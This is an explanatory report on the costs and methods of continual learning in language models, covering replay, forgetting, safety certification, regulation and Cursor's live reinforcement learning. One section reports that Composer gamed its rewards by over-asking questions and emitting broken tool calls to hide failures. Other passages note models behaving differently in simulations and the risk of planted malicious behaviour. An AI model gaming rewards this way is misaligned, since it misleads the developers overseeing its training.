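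In the third experiment, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It was trained on the reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking, because each year's score is based on only 50 held-out reports and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

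In the last experiment, which comes closest to office work, an agent carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model completed no three-step chains before training, and 40.0% after training on the larger model's successful attempts. On single steps, the trained model reached 60.0% and beat the larger model even when the larger model had the playbook. Training made the smaller model roughly competitive with one four times its size, which would reduce the cost of every later task. But someone first had to run the larger model to produce the training data, which for three-step chains came from 1,360 successful attempts.

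The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. That may be true for small models, but the argument for notes depends on larger models getting better at writing and using them.

### Compressing a text instead of rereading it

Several methods fall between notes and ordinary training. A Cartridge is a short, trained replacement for the results a model stores when it reads a long text. Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained it to predict the text. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than reading it requires, but it did badly on other kinds of questions.

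Having the model quiz itself gave better results. It reads a section, writes a question about it, and answers. The system then trains the cache until the model makes nearly the same predictions with the cache as it does with the full text. On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of ordinary reading with 38.6 times less memory on average, and one chip could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Ordinary serving software can load these trained caches because it already keeps a separate cache for each conversation.

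Training a good Cartridge for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or $8 at $2 per chip-hour. *KVShareArena* (2026) gives a formula for when a saved cache has repaid the time spent building it:

number of reads = time to build ÷ (time to read the full text − time to use the cache − time to load it).

Building a Cartridge takes 14,400 chip-seconds. By the 2N rule, reading 100,000 tokens with Llama 8B takes about 5 seconds on one chip at the speed DeepSeek reached in training, but attention more than doubles the arithmetic at that length, so 12 seconds is more realistic. If loading and using the Cartridge take almost no time, it saves as much chip time as it took to build after about 1,200 reads. That is many reads for one person's files but few for a popular manual. In one workload that *KVShareArena* cites, 3% of the documents served 60% of the requests. An ordinary saved cache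 also avoids rereading, so where the provider already has one, the Cartridge's advantage is its smaller size.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, removed most of the training time. They trained a second network, with 309 million weights, to write an adapter for a 2-billion-parameter model. The main model reads a document once, the second network turns its intermediate results into an adapter, and the main model then answers questions without the text. On a set of questions that require combining facts from long documents, they measured:

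| Method | Score, compared with reading the text | Time to learn one document |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Training on the exact question in advance | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Training on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |

On SQuAD, a test with shorter passages, Doc-to-LoRA achieved 82.5% of the score the model got with the passage in its prompt. In a test with a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of filler, the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer, while reading the text in the prompt took more than 12 gigabytes. However, the adapted model's accuracy began to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens.

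If writing an adapter costs about as much as reading the document once, the break-even point falls from 3k/c to 1/c, which is 10 uses at OpenAI's cached price and 40 at Anthropic's, not counting the cost of training the second network. Speed and memory then matter less than the lost accuracy, because a model that remembers only five sixths of a supplier's terms still needs to look at the contract.

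By October 2026, *Internalizer* (2026) had applied the idea to a much larger model, generating adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model correctly predicted 84.9% of a document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures recall of the text, and the developers had not yet tested the adapters on real tasks.

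Networks that write adapters could also make it easier to move lessons to a new model. *vSFT* (2026) points out that a system can store and edit its lessons as text and turn them into adapters only when it needs them. The system can keep the text when the model changes, but the network that writes the adapters has to fit the new model. Internalizer keeps most of that network the same across models and replaces only thin layers at either end.

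### Can written notes teach a skill?

Patel's objection to notes is about skills more than cost. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he returned to the saxophone students and argued that even notes from an endless line of them wouldn't be enough, because at some point the experience has to accumulate in the brain. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AIs need at work.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* replies by separating information from general ability. A model that answers a company's phones can keep notes on the company's products and customers. Better reasoning comes with the next model, which the developer trains a few months later. According to the post, notes have worked poorly so far because writing a useful one requires a model to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and to guess how that copy will interpret the note. The post proposes training this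 skill directly by having one copy write notes and scoring how well other copies do with them, though the author hadn't tested this.

This answers Patel only if the skill is general enough for the developer to include in the next model. A video editor's sense of one company's audience may never be that general, and Epoch accepts that a text summary loses much of that kind of knowledge. But a large enough context window could hold the recorded work itself, and a model could use its idle time to study the record and find connections, or store what it learned in a trained cache. That would reduce Patel's problem, though months of screenshots take billions of tokens. A long context window also isn't enough by itself. Epoch describes models that ran a simulated vending-machine business and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

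The chip-program experiment in TTT-Discover is close to a direct test of the saxophone argument. With fixed weights, passing text from one attempt to the next produced most of the speed-up, but the system beat the best human program only when it also updated the weights. The experiment covered one problem with an exact score, and a stronger model might have got further with text alone. But writing faster chip programs is part of the work a self-improving AI would do, and the gain could easily justify paying for both stored text and weight updates.

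## Preventing forgetting and testing every new version

When developers update a model, they have to protect its existing abilities and test the new version. Protecting those abilities adds to the training compute. Testing can cost more than the training itself if people have to examine every version.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Many abilities share the same weights, but each update is calculated only from the current training data. If that data contains only legal text, the calculation doesn't account for any harm to the model's German, and this harm adds up over thousands of updates.

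In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they trained an adapter. This was a severe test, because each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact.

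A model can also lack the spare capacity to learn something new without forgetting something old. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, after which it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish and keep its English. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 22 tokens per parameter, counting all 671 billion parameters, so limited capacity is probably not the main problem for a model like that. It may be the main problem for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

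### Replaying old data

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old training text with the new. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much replay helps by training a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 12.4 billion tokens of legal and general text in different proportions. They also tried merging, which takes a weighted average of the old and new models' weights.

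| Method | Error on legal text (1.492 before training) | Increase in error on general text | Average drop in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 points |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 points |
| 50% replay, about twice the training | 0.976 | 0.057 | 4.6 points |
| Merging, 80% new model | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 points |
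| Merging, 40% new model | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 points |

A small amount of replay can greatly reduce forgetting. Using 10% replay made the increase in error on general text 77% smaller and almost halved the drop in test scores. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found, in an experiment with biographies, that 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge.

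To add replay to the cost of an update, let p be the share of old text in the training data. Training on the same amount of new text then takes 1/(1 − p) times as many tokens in total, so the compute per token served becomes

2N(1 + 3fk/(1 − p)).

The model in the earlier example has 100 billion active parameters, was originally trained on 20 trillion tokens, serves 60 trillion a year, and trains twice on a tenth of those. Without replay, it trains on 12 trillion tokens a year, 60% of the original training. With 20% replay, it trains on 15 trillion, or 75%, and total compute rises from 1.6 to 1.75 times that of a fixed-weight model. With 50% replay, it trains on 24 trillion tokens a year, more than in the original run.

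The formula may overstate the cost of small amounts of replay. Thede and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens the same, so more replay meant less legal text. With 20% replay, the error on legal text didn't change, probably because the model had already seen enough of it. With 50%, the error rose, and doubling the training removed most of the increase, as the formula would predict.

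Lin and colleagues object that a model with more experience has more to review. Suppose a model learns the same amount every day and once a month reviews everything it has learned since release. After a year, each month's training would include 12 times as much old material as new. Keeping old material to a fixed share of the training data avoids this growth, but the model then reviews each piece of old material less and less often.

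Replay can also focus on what the model is forgetting. *Replay on Demand* describes a method that compares the model's current error on each old passage with its error before the update, then replays the passages where the error has risen. It scores two candidate passages for every one it trains on, which adds 4N operations to the usual 6N per training token. It also needs a second model trained on the new material, though a smaller model can be used for this or to choose all the data in advance. On legal text, the method limited the drop in test scores to 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary 20% replay. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess the right share of replay, but this matters less to a company that updates its model every day and can adjust the share as it goes.

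A developer who doesn't have the old training data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave a small Llama model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages that resembled its original training data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. This nearly eliminated forgetting. Generating these passages adds 2N operations per token, and comparing the new predictions with the old ones may add another 2N.

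### Limiting how much the model changes

Smaller steps also reduce forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps the model needed. Replay let them use large steps without much forgetting, so needing fewer steps can offset some of the compute that replay adds.

Another approach keeps training close to what the model would have written anyway. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT, the method that held up best when a model learned tools, finance and biology in turn. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt. A second copy answers without the example, and training moves its predictions towards those of the first. In the paper's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills in sequence and kept all of them. Because SDFT generates answers during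 training, it needed about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training and took about four times as long. In the example above, without replay, total compute would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 times that of a fixed-weight model.

Sparse updates change only a few weights. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only a few of them. For each batch, they identified the slots it used much more than ordinary text does, and trained only the top 500. The model learned at least as many trivia facts as it did with the other methods, and its general-knowledge score fell by only 11%. Counting slot use takes little arithmetic, but the method requires a model with memory layers. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added such layers to an existing small model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*.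 The model's score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points with hardly any forgetting, but ordinary training and adapters produced larger gains.

Merging takes even less compute, since averaging two sets of weights requires a single pass of a few operations per weight. In the legal experiment, a merge weighted 80% toward the new model scored about as well on the general tests as 10% replay. But its error on general text was much higher, so the tests may not have measured all of the damage.

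### Learning twenty facts one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns facts one at a time and never reviews them. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained an adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

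Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. Right after learning a fact by repetition, a model could often recite it but not use it. Its score was 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when they required a correct answer to the question. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

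The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about earlier facts, under the stricter grading.

| When the researchers tested the model | Repeated statements | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| After ten later facts | 9% | 44% |
| After all twenty facts | 1% | 46% |
| After all twenty facts, with a second set of facts | 3% | 37% |

How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned the later ones. When it learned a fact by repetition and the next ten from varied examples, it correctly answered 48% of questions about the first fact. With the two methods swapped, it correctly answered 8%. Repetition also moved the weights further, which may explain part of the difference.

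On questions that required using a fact, the model trained on varied examples answered about 46% correctly from its weights, and 77% when the researchers put the fact back in the prompt. The updates also lowered the model's score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions from 81% to 62%. This strengthens the case for keeping a few short facts in notes.

Self-distillation did worse here than direct training on varied examples, with 27% to 31% retention. Model size may be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their self-distillation method does worse than ordinary training in a 3-billion-parameter model, which is too weak at learning from its prompt to be a good teacher. The method does increasingly well in larger models.

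The task was also harder than usual because most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and the researchers didn't use replay. But full replay, which reviews every earlier fact at each step, would have taken 210 single-fact training rounds instead of 20. For 1,000 facts, it would multiply the training by about 500. Saving up lessons and training on them together avoids most of that extra training, which favours nightly updates over immediate ones.

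### When a network stops learning well

Researchers have known for more than two decades that a network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that it appears in modern networks after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. They addressed it by resetting parts of the network that had become nearly inactive.

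Most of the early evidence came from small networks and image tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. Every model eventually got slower, though the effect was small and larger models took longer to show it. The researchers estimated that it begins after T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back:

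T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.83.

For a billion parameters, that is 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where an earlier study found that models of this size became harder to train further. For 100 billion, it is about 81 trillion tokens. A 100-billion-parameter model that started with 20 trillion and added 15 trillion a year would reach that total about four years after release. This estimate is very uncertain because the model is over 300 times larger than any in the experiment. But if developers replace their models every year or so, loss of plasticity may never become a practical problem.

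### Is lost certification the main cost?

Even an update that causes no forgetting produces a different model from the one the developer tested. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main cost of continual learning in deployment "is not GPU time; it is loss of certification". Benchmark reports, safety reviews, customers' own tests and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights, so someone has to redo them after an update.

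One remedy, in-cell learning, uses the rounding in compressed models. Many released models store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. If the neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2 in the released file. In-cell learning lets the weight move only within that range, called its cell, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file exactly. The update is stored in a separate file, which takes 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for a model of around 30 billion parameters, and deleting it restores the released model.

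The method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts in published Qwen and Gemma models, but it did not prevent forgetting by itself. After five later updates, a model trained without replay kept 19% of what it had learned from the first task, compared with 85% when replay was used. The cells also fill up. The researchers estimated that those in a 1.7-billion-parameter model could hold a total of 2.3 to 3.4 times what the model learned from its first task.

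A developer can make room by rounding the updated weights again, but this creates a new file that needs its own approval. With replay and a new file after every second task, an 8-billion-parameter model kept at least 93% of what it had learned from each of five earlier tasks. But it became worse at learning new ones. In one run, it recalled 76% of the first task's facts right after training on them, but only 38% of the sixth's.

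The larger problem is that customers use the updated weights, not the rounded ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. The method gives a company a tested version to return to if an update goes wrong, but the company still has to test the update. Liu and colleagues also don't give a price for certification, so their claim about the main cost needs a separate estimate.

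### How testing costs grow with the number of versions

Suppose an automated test suite has 10,000 tasks, and the model tries each one five times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of a billion tokens. DeepSeek's chip rental was about 52 cents per million tokens written, which would be about $1.40 for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Including scoring, one run of the suite costs perhaps $2,000. If ten experts also spend two weeks trying to make the model misbehave, at $125 an hour each, that adds $100,000. All of these inputs are assumptions, and a thorough safety review could cost many times more.

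| Testing schedule | Versions a year | Automated tests only | With experts for every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, every quarter | 4 | $8,000 | $0.4 million |
| One shared model, every day | 365 | $0.7 million | $37 million |
| 10,000 customers' models, every quarter | 40,000 | $80 million | $4.1 billion |
| 10,000 customers' models, every day | 3.65 million | $7.3 billion | $372 billion |

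Training on 15 trillion tokens a year costs about $15 million, based on DeepSeek-V3's training cost adjusted for model size. Daily automated tests of a shared model would add 5% to that, while expert reviews of every version would cost more than twice as much as the training. Liu and colleagues are therefore right about models that need human approval for each change, but probably wrong about pooled learning with automated checks. When models learn separately, even automated testing can cost far more than training.

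Software can run any test with a checkable answer, such as programming tasks, exam questions, or a fixed list of requests the model should refuse. It can also compare each version with the last. Looking for dangers that nobody has listed and deciding how much risk is acceptable are harder to automate. If a company released a new version every day, experts who needed two weeks for a review would always report on a version it had already replaced. A company on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's has to rely on automated checks before each release.

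Reusing the same tests also gives bad versions repeated chances to pass. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who keeps retraining will produce 20 bad versions, on average, before one gets through. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating new versions independently of the scores used to select them. It also recommends testing the whole system that customers will use, including its stored notes and tools, so a company can't always save money by testing only the weights.

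### Testing only what changed

Developers can reduce the cost by checking whether an update stayed within its intended area. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers declare this area before training. Afterwards, the old and new models answer the same real questions from outside it, and the developer counts how often their decisions differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

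Most ordinary updates failed this test. When Usama and Qadir trained adapters on a single subject or policy, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's decisions on other subjects, but its accuracy on them rose by 1.1 points, so an overall score would have hidden the changes. They then added training that kept the new model's decisions outside the declared area close to the old model's. After this training, a few hundred to a few thousand questions were enough to certify that at most 5% of those decisions had changed.

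If both models answer 3,000 questions at 500 tokens each, the check costs about $4. Running it daily for 10,000 customers would cost about $15 million a year, compared with $7.3 billion for the full automated suite. But twenty updates that each change 5% of decisions could in principle change all of them, so the developer should also compare each version with the last one that had a full review. The method also doesn't work for open-ended chat, because even with the same model, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of answers.

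*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies a similar approach to whole test suites. Each result is valid for a set period, and the developer reviews it when the period ends or when something it depends on changes. But nearly every result depends on the model's weights, which change every day if the model learns every day. The rule therefore saves money only if the developer also decides how large a change must be to trigger a review.

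### Can regulators evaluate a system that keeps changing?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing depends on fixed weights. Evaluators test one model and write a report, but if the system keeps learning, its users are soon working with a different model. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that passes every test before release. Over six months, the assistant learns about software attacks from legitimate security researchers. It also learns that users who argue with a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less often. The original report is then out of date, even though nobody attacked the assistant.

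Constant testing may not solve this, according to the article, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift before retesting, keeping records of what it learned, and using separate weights for safety behaviour. It also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to check directly whether the parts of a network that produce refusals survive each update, but says the tools don't exist yet.

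A company can usually prevent a model from learning from its tests by saving a copy of the weights, testing it with learning switched off, and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. If the company updates the model in batches, evaluators can examine the fixed version each batch produces before release. Testing is harder when a model changes in the middle of a task, because no one can test the new weights before they are in use.

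Some rules already allow for planned changes. As Usama and Qadir point out, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a system changes through learning in ways the developer specified in the first assessment, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices.

The article starts from a fixed model, which is also hard to verify today. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None of them published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one in its safety report. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. *Silent Updates* proposes new disclosures or tests when a system gains abilities, when its behaviour drifts, or when a component changes.

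On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel proposed that any government safety evaluations be monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies. He argued that if a model learns every day, the moment between training and release no longer means much, and laws built around it would soon be out of date.

However, a harmful change could go unnoticed between inspections. If it appeared at a random time, the next inspection would be about 45 days away on average with a quarterly schedule, or 15 days with a monthly one. In 45 days, the model in the example would process about 7 trillion tokens. Releasing a new model is also still especially risky if its abilities far exceed its predecessor's, since users could do serious damage before the first inspection.

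A company could reduce both risks by testing major new models before release, running automated checks on every update, and calling in experts early when the checks show a large change. For one shared model, daily automated tests and quarterly expert reviews would cost about $1.1 million a year under the assumptions above, or 8% of its training cost.

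## What companies that update models from live use have reported

Cursor has trained two models on its customers' reactions: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. Recommendation systems, which choose the videos and adverts people see, have learned from their users for much longer. Both are working services that can be used to check the cost estimates, although neither is a general model that learns every kind of job.

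### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Tab runs each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million runs a day. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One way to do this is with a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe one that GitHub Copilot used in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself instead. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing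 nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of success is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

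The calculation behind each update assumes that the suggestions came from the version being updated, so Cursor had to release each new version and collect fresh reactions to its suggestions before training again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests to come in.

The new Tab came out in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Almost all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

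### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase, so a programmer's reaction to its work is harder to score than one press of a key. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor updates it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version.
2. Its software turns their reactions into rewards.
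3. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

The process takes about five hours, and Cursor pools the learning across users. As with Tab, Cursor tries to train each version only on reactions to that version. Even then, the rewards are noisy, and improving the model takes large batches of data.

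Cursor tested its updates to Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the updated model, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%.

The gains are modest, but they come from real work, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. They are hard to convert into a rate of learning because the post gives neither the starting levels nor the number of cycles behind them. The first measure is also weak because a model can raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting only easy ones.

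### How Composer gamed its rewards

While Cursor was training Composer, part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

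The other case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward gaming more likely but also easier to catch. Every part of the system that collects and scores users' reactions gives the model another possible way to cheat. But real users complain when their work doesn't get done, while in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice, but weaker for code that works today and causes trouble next year, because the model is rewarded long before anyone complains.

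Patel raised a related problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. If a model combines lessons from many users, some users could try to teach it a hidden malicious behaviour. Cursor's two cases were accidents that its own staff could see in the data, and a deliberate attack would be harder to find. Either way, a company whose model learns from live use has to pay people to watch what it is learning, and the FLOP formula doesn't include that cost.

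### What one cycle costs

Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). By the 6N rule, one training pass over a billion tokens takes

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, slightly more than DeepSeek's chips reached in training, would need about 133 hours. Cursor says only that a cycle collects "billions" of tokens, so the table gives a range. Its figures assume one pass over every token, a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and a new cycle every five hours all year.

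| Tokens per cycle | 1 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours per cycle | 133 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Cost per cycle | $267 | $1,333 | $2,667 |
| Cost per year | $0.5 million | $2.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Tokens per year | 1.8 trillion | 8.8 trillion | 17.5 trillion |
| Compared with pretraining the base model | 6% | 29% | 58% |

Composer's base model is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for others to build on. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training on about 15 trillion tokens of text, then another 15 trillion of mixed text and images. That comes to about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 5 billion tokens per cycle, Composer's live learning would take more than three years to match that total.

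Cursor also trained Composer 2 extensively before release. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the model came from its base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's own share would then be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to 18,000 live cycles of 5 billion tokens each, or ten years of live training. On these numbers, live learning adds little to the computing needed to build the model.

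Learning probably also adds little to the compute needed for serving. Jackson and colleagues mention trillions of tokens of use but don't say over what period. If Composer processes a trillion tokens a day and learns from 24 billion of them, f is 2.4%, and learning adds about 7% to the compute for serving. If it processed a tenth as many tokens and still learned from 24 billion, learning would add 72%.

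The model size is well established for Composer 2 but not for Composer 1.5, the version in the user test. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but doesn't give its size. Composer 1 came out months before Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, so Composer 1.5 almost certainly had a different base from Composer 2. If Composer 1.5 had half as many active parameters, its updates would have cost half as much.

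Providing enough memory for training could cost more than the computation itself. Cursor trains all 1.04 trillion weights, which at 16 bytes each need 16.6 terabytes of memory, or about 208 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips could train on 5 billion tokens in 3.2 hours, which fits within a five-hour cycle. Reserving them all year would cost $3.6 million, compared with $2.3 million for just the hours they spend training. Cursor has tens of thousands of chips, so 208 would be about 2% of them at most.

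The estimate also leaves out the cost of testing, engineers, failed updates and the systems that collect reactions. At DeepSeek's serving costs, running a billion-token test suite would add about $450 per cycle, not counting scoring, which is a third of the cost of training on 5 billion tokens.

Sending out new weights, on the other hand, is quick and uses little bandwidth. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but reinforcement learning changes it only slightly at each step. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes sending only the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. Fireworks runs Composer's inference during training. Its Dmytro Dzhulgakov said in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that a transfer usually takes less than a minute and that each server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights.

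Live learning might pay for itself. If the 10.3% fall in latency came from shorter answers, serving costs would fall by about as much, which is more than the 7% that learning adds in the trillion-token example. But latency can also fall without using fewer tokens. Composer 2's training in simulated tasks penalised long sessions, and the model learned, among other things, to make several tool calls at once, which shortens the wait more than it reduces the computing.

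### Why Cursor still does most of its training in simulation

Inefficient use of hardware may explain why Cursor doesn't rely more on live learning, which appears to be cheap and uses real work. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live reinforcement learning is currently "pretty inefficient". In simulated training, the chips that generate attempts and the chips that learn from them can all work at the same time, because the learning chips use some attempts from slightly older versions of the model. This slightly reduces accuracy. Live training waits for reactions to the current version, so chips sit idle, and Cursor has to take large steps to make each update worthwhile.

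A simulation can also repeat a task. Dzhulgakov described giving a model 16 or 128 attempts at the same problem and comparing the results, which shows fairly precisely which behaviour worked. A real user makes a request once and sees one attempt, and a bad attempt wastes the user's time as well as computing.

Live use also doesn't save much arithmetic. Cassano said that a well-run system should spend about three times as much computing on training as on generating attempts, which matches the 6N and 2N in the formula. When customers' sessions replace simulated ones, the company avoids the 2N, a quarter of the total. It also avoids running simulated computers, of which Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands per cluster. The main gain is realism. Cassano said that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production, and Jackson and colleagues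 point out that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

Live learning can't build a model from nothing either, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, and Dzhulgakov called the live stage the "cherry on top". The gains fit that description, since Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Live updates brought changes of only 2% or 3%, though the measures are too different for an exact comparison.

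Longer tasks also slow the update cycle. Most users now react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten its cycle for now, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer. A company that wants reactions only to the current version can't update every five hours if a task takes two days.

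### Recommendation systems learned from use first

By 2022, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a recommendation system that updated every few minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of weights in a recommendation model. Some weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or advert. The rest are shared across all users and items, and they combine the embeddings to predict what a person will click. Whole models take up several terabytes, most of it embeddings.

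Training on a video click significantly changes only a few embeddings, so Monolith sends the recently changed embeddings to the live system every few minutes and the shared weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute and each holds 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes.

The team tested how much the frequency matters by replaying a public record of advert clicks. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advert above a random unclicked one, which would be 50% for guessing.

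| How often the live model received new weights | Score |
|---|---|
| Never, after the first five days of data | 79.4% |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66% |
| Every hour | 79.78% |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of the total gain, and shortening the interval from an hour to half an hour added almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The gain was far larger than in the replay, and the age of the comparison model may explain part of the difference. ByteDance chose to update as often as its computing costs and reliability allowed.

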